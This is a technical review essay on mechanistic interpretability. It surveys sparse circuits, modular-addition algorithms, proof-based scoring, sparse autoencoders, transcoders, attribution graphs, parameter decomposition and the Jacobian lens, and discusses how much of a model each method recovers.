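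The researchers then interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The simplest one predicts whether a piece of quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the mark's type from the second neuron to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

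Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If this explanation is right, the network should close a long nested list with one bracket when it needs two, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the complete network does make this mistake, as do dense networks of similar ability. The researchers also made the network add an extra bracket by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

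These predictions are better evidence than any ablation score, because the explanation revealed mistakes the researchers were not looking for. However, the researchers chose the three tasks because the circuits looked simple. The bracket explanation is also incomplete. Its 6 channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and it omits other components with another 1,217 connections.

The search for small circuits can also mislead. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar networks on short stories and pruned them for a nonsense task. The correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, though nothing in the stories should have taught the network this task. By comparison, choosing correctly between "he" and "she" took about 10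 nodes.

Drori also tried a simplified version of indirect object identification, with prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him". Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full network was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have been using the first person's gender. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found only a circuit that relied on the second person's gender, which fails when both genders are the same.

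Drori concluded that the pruning algorithm is flawed but drew no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori's experiments also set removed nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values. Using zero usually gives smaller circuits and may make them less faithful. The pruning problem makes the sixteenfold reduction in circuit size harder to interpret. It matters less for the bracket circuit, because Gao and colleagues confirmed that circuit's predictions on the complete network.

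Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by studying when each weight matters across all the kinds of text the network was trained on. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the network's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For example, one weight in OpenAI's network matters at the words "import" and "from".

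A rule had to apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere had to undo at most 25%. The researchers then rescored each rule on ten samples of new text, and counted it as reliable if its average score clearly passed. They tested weights sampled from the neuron layers of four networks:

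| Network | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse network | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse network | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense network | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but 85% of the surviving weights in the best network still have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as lower bounds, because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens and not to meaning. They also point out that weights set to zero need no explanation, so most of the network's parameters are accounted for. This is true mainly because training removed so many weights. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

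Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited neuron activity instead of connections. They trained a five-layer network, with about 21 million parameters in its neuron layers, on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can fire on any token. They had a language model describe 100 of the neurons and then use each description to guess which passages activate that neuron. The model guessed correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense network with the same loss and 50% for random guessing.

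The circuits in this network are small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability that the full network gives to "eat". At most 50 neurons were enough to meet the same standard for 14 of 15 other prompts, and the median was 12. But each of these circuits explains one prediction on one prompt, whereas the OpenAI circuits cover a whole task. They also contain only neurons, so they don't explain what the attention heads do. With the 11 neurons removed, the network still gave "eat" a fifth of its original probability.

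Both kinds of sparsity have drawbacks. Weight-sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense networks of similar ability, partly because AI chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues think sparse networks will probably never come close to dense ones in efficiency, and they have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train special models a downside that the group accepts because the circuits are so clean. Korznikov and colleagues' network needed eight times as many neurons per layer as a dense one with the same loss. They hope large models could accommodate this, since some existing designs already have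 many more neurons than they use at once.

### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

Rebuilding a circuit by hand is a stricter test than disabling everything around it. The classic example is the curve detectors in InceptionV1. An early study, *Curve Detectors*, chose them as a test case because artificial curves are easy to generate and because curve detectors are only a modest step from edge detectors, which researchers already agreed networks often form.

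Each detector responds to curves at a particular orientation and builds on earlier neurons that detect lines and edges. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out this algorithm from the weights and used it to write an artificial version from scratch. This is the circuit of about 50,000 parameters that Olah described to 80,000 Hours. When shown synthetic curves across a range of radii and orientations, the artificial neurons responded approximately like the natural ones.

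However, an approximate match leaves the remaining differences unexplained, and synthetic curves are only a small sample of possible images. The circuit also makes up less than 1% of InceptionV1's roughly 7 million parameters. Curves are an unusually favourable case because they have an exact geometric description, which nobody has for a feature such as a floppy ear.

### Two ways to add on a clock

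In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) set out to explain a whole network trained to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. The network added numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping back to 0 at 113. It had 4 attention heads and 512 neurons, and its published dimensions imply about 226,000 parameters. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It memorised those quickly but learned to answer the others only much later, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

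The network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. It does the same for the other number, b. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two angles using standard identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer c a score:

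cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On an ordinary clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so adding 10 and 5 means adding angles of 300° and 150°. Their cosines are 0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and 0.5. By the identities, the sum has a cosine of −0.43 + 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, so its angle is 90°, or 3 hours. The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 each score 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

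On a clock with 113 numbers, k = 1 would give the nearest wrong answers a score of 0.998, barely below the right answer's score of 1. The network widens this gap by adding up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues supported this account with several results. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine at each of five frequencies, reproduced the map from neurons to output scores with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. The cosine formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss fell.

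This explanation is almost complete. Some of the variation in the scores remains unexplained, and the simple formulas fit most but not all of the neurons. The unexplained part is probably mostly noise left over from training, since the formula performs better than the network. A complete explanation would still need to include it, because it affects the outputs.

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a very similar network adds differently. They used a clock with 59 numbers and fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, which removed an easy way for the network to multiply. The network still placed the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

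On the ordinary clock, the average of the points for 10 and 5 lies on the line that runs through the centre at 45° and 225°. The average of the points for 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies on the same line. Each answer has its own line, and the area around each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza. The network only has to determine which pair of slices contains the average. It can do this with absolute values, which its neurons compute easily.

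The Pizza method has a weakness that the Clock method doesn't. Two numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their average at the centre, where all the lines meet. On an ordinary clock, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their average there, even though their sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles on which the numbers have different spacing. It was 32.8% accurate with a single circle and 91.4% accurate with three. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula only 75%.

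Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the Clock method, and gradually changing the attention caused a sharp switch between Clock and Pizza. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas at once, and others used more complicated methods. As with the ten Pythia versions, an explanation of one network may not fit another that is nearly identical. Still, people could understand both methods and tell them apart with simple measurements. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind the different solutions. If that is right, researchers could reuse the abstract part of the explanation, but they would still have to work out how each network implements the algorithm.

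### Explanations that prove a minimum accuracy

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes scoring an explanation of a network by using it to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. An explanation scores better if the proof guarantees a higher accuracy or is shorter, meaning that it takes less computation to check.

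Researchers have written proofs about the accuracy of very small transformers that pick out the largest of a few numbers. The simplest proof runs the network on every input. With four numbers that can each take 64 values, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works, and it would be infeasible for a language model. An explanation of the network can shorten the proof. If the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, the proof can check those two facts about the weights once instead of checking every combination of inputs.

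Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations led to better guarantees. This suggests that proof length and the quality of the guarantee measure understanding. Both measures also avoid the arbitrary choices about ablation that affect the results for GPT-2 small.

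The main difficulty is that small errors build up. An explanation typically describes the weights as a simple pattern plus an irregular remainder. In practice the irregularities largely cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the case where they don't. For example, 100 independent errors of equal size and random sign typically add up to about 10 times the size of one error, but a proof based only on their size must allow for 100 times. Each further step in the computation can widen this gap until the guarantee is useless, even if the explanation is largely right. Describing the remainder exactly would fix this but make the proof very long.

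### Tiny networks that still resist explanation

ARC asks for an estimate of a network's accuracy instead of a guaranteed minimum, so it doesn't have to assume the worst about every small error. It compares this estimate with one made by sampling the network's answers on random inputs, and wants its estimate to be at least as accurate for the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to beat because, for a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 runs typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of its true accuracy.

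ARC's AlgZoo collection contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The 32-parameter network finds the position of the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to shorten the analysis, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They could not do this for the 432-parameter network, which takes ten numbers one at a time and updates its 16 neurons after each one.

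They did work out part of that network. Two of its neurons together track the largest number so far. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and the other holds how much the latest number exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. After 0.3, 1.2, 0.7 and 1.9, the neurons are at about 1.2 and 0.7. At the next step the network adds these to get the new maximum, 1.9. Some other neurons use this pair to find the largest number when one recent number is left out. This is useful because if the number left out is the largest, the result is the second-largest.

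ARC's researchers understood five neurons this way, but most of the other eleven have many more connections, and nobody has found a simple description of them. The researchers' design for the task uses 22 neurons to compute all ten of these "leave one out" maximums. The trained network has only 16, so it can't be a straightforward copy of that design. The researchers' descriptions of its neurons are approximate, and the errors grow for more complicated neurons. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection, including this one.

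ARC argues that understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large language models, which can easily do the same tasks. This is partly convincing, because a complete explanation of a language model would have to cover how it finds the second-largest number in a list. But its method might be easier to understand than that of a network that has to fit the whole task into 16 neurons. Gao and colleagues found that making a network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and its circuits smaller.

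Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. The modular addition network has about 500 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network but is much better understood, because the same few waves appear throughout it. Nanda and colleagues identified an algorithm and showed that it fits the weights and activations closely, but ARC also sets a different standard for the smaller network, which is an explanation good enough to calculate how often it fails.

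ARC's kind of estimate can work on larger networks if their structure is simple enough. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that does this for wide networks with random weights by tracking how each layer transforms the whole distribution of inputs. These networks are untrained, so the method doesn't have to handle the structure that training creates. People can also run the method without understanding the network. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'". People could eventually use it to estimate how often a model will fail without having a complete account of how the model works.

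### From small networks to large ones

Some trained networks have explanations that people can follow. The modular addition network learned to use trigonometry without being programmed to, and three lines of algebra describe nearly everything it does. But researchers mostly choose tasks that they already know how to solve in a few steps, such as adding numbers or matching quotation marks. Language models also do things for which nobody has a short procedure, such as judging whether an argument is persuasive. The successes with small networks can't rule out the possibility, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

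These small networks would be more informative about large models if different networks formed similar circuits, as Olah and colleagues conjectured. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, write that without such similarity, efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed. The evidence is mixed. Dense networks made the same bracket mistake as the sparse one, but changing the attention was enough to switch a network from the Clock method to the Pizza method.

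Gao and colleagues tested the similarity more directly by training a sparse network together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense network. When they changed the sparse network's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark and translated the change into the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two networks share at least some structure, but the experiments cover only two signals in a four-layer model.

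Researchers can also use small networks to test the tools for studying large ones. Nobody knows the right list of features for a large model, so there is nothing to check a sparse autoencoder's findings against. Korznikov and colleagues could check them because the output of each neuron layer in their network is, by design, a sum of contributions from eight known neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer and compared its features with the real neurons. The average match was 0.47, where 1 is perfect. A transcoder, which learns to imitate the layer's whole computation instead of only redescribing its output, reached 0.71. The layer fits the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders exactly, so the autoencoder's low score is a reason for caution about the features they find in large models.

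Korznikov and colleagues used the same network to test superposition. They trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. Each ordinary neuron combined about 150 of the sparse ones, often with unrelated meanings, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. One combined neurons that promote words for body parts, verbs and expressions of time. Because the experiment forced the smaller layer to imitate a larger one, it shows how polysemantic neurons can arise but doesn't establish that they arise this way in large language models.

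## How much of a large language model current methods recover

Nanda and colleagues could reverse-engineer the modular addition network by hand because the same few waves appear throughout its weights. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for a large language model, so researchers instead use a computer to rewrite all or part of the model in terms of pieces they hope are simpler. The rewritten model never behaves exactly like the original, and the difference gives some idea of how much the pieces leave out.

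### Sparse autoencoders

If a network overlaps its features, as the superposition hypothesis supposes, nobody can read them off neuron by neuron. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them again. The entries in its dictionary are directions, usually many more than the layer has numbers, and it adds them up in different strengths:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x̂ is an attempted reconstruction of the activations x. The d's are the directions in the dictionary, each f is the strength of one feature, and b is a constant. The strengths can't be negative, and most should be zero. If every direction has length 1, training tries to minimise:

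loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the dictionary has three directions: car (1, 0), dog (−0.5, 0.87) and boat (−0.5, −0.87). For some photograph the activations are 2 and 0.087. With λ = 0.2 and b = 0, three possible descriptions compare as follows:

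| Description | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 car + 0.1 dog | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 car | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 1.9 car | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The third description has the lowest loss, even though the first is exact. The third is easy to read, but it understates the car and drops the second neuron's 0.087. That omission doesn't matter if the 0.087 was noise, but if it came from a small dog in the background, the autoencoder has failed to represent it.

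In October 2023, Anthropic researchers used this method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model, according to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's list of its interpretability papers. A major worry was that the method would not work on models people use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token halfway through its layers.

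Many of the features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. The features could also reveal steps in a computation. The correct completion of "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" is "Sacramento", and the five features that mattered most for that answer concerned Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt, so looking only at the most active features would have missed it. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked.

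On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations across tokens, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

The labels on the working features are also less reliable than they look. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response to Templeton and colleagues' paper, objects to naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly, because the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already found that the feature activates more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. A label that fits only the strongest activations can't be used to predict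 what the feature will do the rest of the time.

### What the residue costs

The share of variance explained is hard to interpret, because a small part of the activations can strongly affect the output. A more direct test is to put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how well it still predicts text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this with GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million features for a layer five-sixths of the way through. A sparsity penalty understates how active features are, as in the example above, so they dropped it and kept only the k strongest features on each token. Only 7% of their features were dead.

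Earlier researchers replaced a layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and compared the damage with that from setting the whole layer to zero. The GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2% on this measure, but even a poor reconstruction scores well because setting the layer to zero damages the model so badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is normally 2, rises to 12 with the layer at zero, and rises to 2.18 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction avoids 9.82 of the 10-point increase, or 98.2%, but the remaining increase of 0.18 can still be a large loss of ability.

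When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with their reconstruction, the altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing. This measure is harsh because a model's loss falls slowly late in training, so a slight increase in loss corresponds to a great deal of computing. But models acquire many of their rarer abilities during those last small improvements, and a complete explanation would have to include them.

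A larger dictionary helps only up to a point. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of variance left unexplained, given the size of the dictionary and the number k of active features. One part of it shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. The other part does not depend on the dictionary's size:

floor = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × ln k)

The floor is about 20% with k = 32 and 18% with k = 128. If the formula holds beyond the sizes they tested, about a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained even with an unlimited dictionary. They were not sure why. The activations may contain noise, or structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture. Noise would matter little, but such structure would mean this method alone can never give a full account. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

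### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations but not how the model computed them. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way to address this. A transcoder is a wider layer that imitates the whole computation of a neuron layer, with only a few units active at a time. Researchers can use it to follow the computation from one feature to the next without going through the original neurons.

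In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a replacement model that uses a cross-layer transcoder in place of all the neuron layers and keeps the original attention heads. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that neuron layer and every later one. This shortens the chains that people have to follow, because one feature can stand for a computation that the original model repeats over many layers.

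The largest transcoder, with 30 million features, was trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model released in October 2024. Its reconstructions had an average error of 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model had an error of 11.5%.

When researchers ran the replacement for the 18-layer model on its own, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement failed to match the original on the other half because small errors build up quickly, as each layer works on the imperfect output of the layers before it.

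To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model. They add an error term at each layer to make up the difference from the original, and hold fixed which tokens each attention head attends to. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because the error terms correct every mismatch, so the identical output is not evidence that the features are right.

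From the corrected model they draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the link from one feature to another is:

link = activation of the first feature × weight between the two

A feature's total input is the sum of the links leading into it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so an algorithm removes those with little influence on the answer. It typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, while the share of the behaviour explained falls by about 20%.

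*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". There was also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The researchers tested this account on the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

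The researchers also found that the model sometimes chose a rhyme before starting the line, though they had guessed that it did so on reaching the end. When asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before that line began, and changing them at that point changed the line's last word. The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

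These are success cases. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the findings covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is a rough judgement of how often the graphs gave insight, and does not measure how much of the model they explain.

Ameisen and colleagues describe several reasons for the failures. One is that the original method took as given which tokens the attention heads attended to, so it couldn't explain why they attended to them. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it picks option B because of a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model identifies 1945 as the right answer, because that happens in the attention heads. In July 2025, Anthropic's researchers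 published a method that explains attention in terms of interactions between features and adds these interactions to the graphs.

Error terms can also make up most of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malicious code with scrambled capitals and spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not trace what had led to the refusal. Safety researchers most need explanations for unusual inputs like this one, and a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on them.

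The replacement model may also reach the right answer by a different mechanism than the original. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, a per-layer transcoder showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated Copenhagen features into its first layer, which hid this interaction. If the features in the original model also strengthen one another across layers, the cross-layer transcoder's simpler graph is wrong.

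The researchers tested how closely the corrected replacement matches the original model by making the same change in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. The graphs are thus good sources of hypotheses about a model, but each hypothesis has to be tested separately on the original.

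### Splitting the weights

Autoencoders and transcoders are new components trained to imitate the model. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. If it works, explaining the pieces directly explains the network.

The latest version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper led by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire. It splits each grid of weights W into a sum of very simple grids:

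W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each piece measures how much of one pattern, v, is present in the incoming activations and adds another pattern, u, to the output in proportion. If v = (1, 1) and u = (2, 0), for example, the piece sums its two inputs, sends twice the sum to the first output and adds nothing to the second. The method can use more pieces than the grid has rows or columns, so it can handle overlapping features.

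A grid like this can be split in endless ways, so training searches for a split in which each input needs as few pieces as possible and each piece matters on few inputs. A second, small network predicts which pieces the model needs for a given token. It should then be possible to remove the other pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.

The last condition is strict because two pieces may push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both then changes nothing, so they would both count as irrelevant under a simpler test, even though removing either one alone changes the output. There are too many combinations to try them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues try random ones and also use an optimiser to search for those that change the output most.

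They applied the method to a four-layer language model that they had trained themselves, with 67 million parameters. They left out the weights that translate between tokens and activations, and split the other 28 million into 38,912 pieces. Training ended up using about 10,000 of these, and a typical token needed 205. To measure what the pieces recover, Bushnaq and colleagues used the same computing-based yardstick that OpenAI's researchers had applied to GPT-4:

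| Pieces in use | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with any predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above one half | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82% means little by itself, because all the pieces together nearly add up to the original weights. The lower rows are the real test, since the explanation depends on being able to ignore most pieces on any given token. The measure is also sensitive, since an increase of 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that they replaced nearly the whole model, whereas the 10% for GPT-4 came from replacing one layer. This counts in the method's favour, but GPT-4 is vastly larger, and comparing by training compute also assumes that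 the developers trained both models about equally efficiently.

The deliberately damaging combinations remain a problem. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, the altered model's predictions had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.8 from the original's. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25, and the researchers acknowledge that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" at that point, though they argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. Nobody has settled how robust a faithful account should be, so it's unclear how much this counts against the method.

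The decomposition is also not much shorter than the model. Based on the model's published dimensions, each piece consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so 10,000 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original weights. But the decomposition organises these numbers, so that for a given token people have to consider only about 0.3 to 0.8 million of them, in pieces that mostly seem to have recognisable roles. Bushnaq and colleagues used their understanding of some pieces to manually change how the model predicts words for emotions.

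Parameter decomposition lost less performance than transcoders for a given number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested all the methods on the same objectives, although parameter decomposition did better when the test differed from the training. Earlier researchers had applied its predecessor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, to a single layer of the larger GPT-2 small, but the 67-million-parameter model is the largest that anyone has decomposed nearly in full and scored in this way. *Interpreting language model parameters* (2026), the announcement of the work, calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". This is still a prediction, because models with trillions of parameters are more than ten thousand times larger than the one the researchers decomposed.

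### Comparisons with simpler tools

If a dictionary of features captured the concepts a model uses, it should help detect those concepts. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by comparing how well sparse autoencoders and linear probes recognised harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that differed from the training examples. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with the weights fitted to labelled examples, and is one of the simplest detectors. The autoencoders did worse, which contributed to the team's decision to give them lower priority.

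Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion over many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Autoencoders occasionally did best on an individual dataset, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. The researchers had looked for settings that should favour autoencoders, such as finding spurious correlations and spotting poor-quality data. They write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline. The two projects are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

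These results measure how useful a dictionary is, not how much of the model it recovers, but the two are probably connected. A probe can use all the information in the activations, while a detector built on an autoencoder can use only what the dictionary captures. The gap could plausibly arise because some of the information about harmful intent is in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, or because the dictionary splits the concept into too many features.

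Ameisen and colleagues found direct evidence that general features fragment into narrower ones. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found only narrower features that each covered some of the prompts, and the features became less general as the dictionary grew. Specific features can also take over cases from broader ones, leaving, for example, a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles. If the features change with the size of the dictionary, they can't simply be the model's own parts. A larger dictionary recovers more of the computation, but its features may be further from the units people want.

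Untrained networks provide another check, because a method that finds meaningful structure in random weights must be supplying some of it. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps failed this check when they matched an algorithm perfectly to models that could not do the task. Their experiment did not involve sparse autoencoders, whose reconstructions are linear sums, but the same reasoning applies to them. Readable features are weak evidence about what training has produced unless the same procedure gives a clearly worse result on random weights. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse network provides a different kind of control, in which the autoencoder's features matched the known neurons only moderately well.

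Defenders of dictionary methods can reply that probes serve a different purpose. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find what someone has already thought to look for. Nobody would have trained a probe for "rabbit" at a line break without first suspecting that the model plans its rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to a microscope, whose usefulness depends on the discoveries it leads to, and think case studies are the best way to judge a method. Kantamneni and colleagues also say they can't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

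Others may hope that better training will fix the defects. Dead features made up 65% of Anthropic's largest dictionary and 7% of OpenAI's weeks later, though the dictionaries were trained on different models. Ameisen and colleagues suggest addressing fragmentation with hierarchical dictionaries, which contain both general and specific features. These replies are good reasons to use features to generate hypotheses, but much weaker evidence that a large enough dictionary would list all of a model's parts.

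### Reading a model without explaining all of it

The 2026 Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding the concepts in a model's activations that the model could put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. Unlike attempts at full reverse-engineering, the method is not meant to account for every part of the model.

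The method rests on the Jacobian, a grid of numbers that records how much each number in the model's final layer would shift if someone slightly changed each number in an earlier layer. The researchers compute this grid for many positions in 1,000 texts, including the effects on later tokens, and take the average:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at this layer)

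To read a set of activations h, researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of the words that h would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate the model's general readiness to mention something from how it uses that thing in one text.

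In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer, and when they replaced it with "Rugby" inside the model, the model answered "Rugby".

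The lens can express at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations as a short list of words, but that part can strongly influence what the model reports. The researchers divided the model's representations of various concepts into the part the lens can express, typically 6 to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the first part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

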